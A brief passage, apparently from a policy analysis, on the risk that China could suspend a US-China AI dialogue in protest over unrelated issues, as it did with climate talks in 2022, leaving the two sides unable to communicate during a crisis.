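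Beijing could also suspend the AI dialogue in protest over an unrelated issue, as it did with climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments might then stop talking during a crisis, when each would be most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack.
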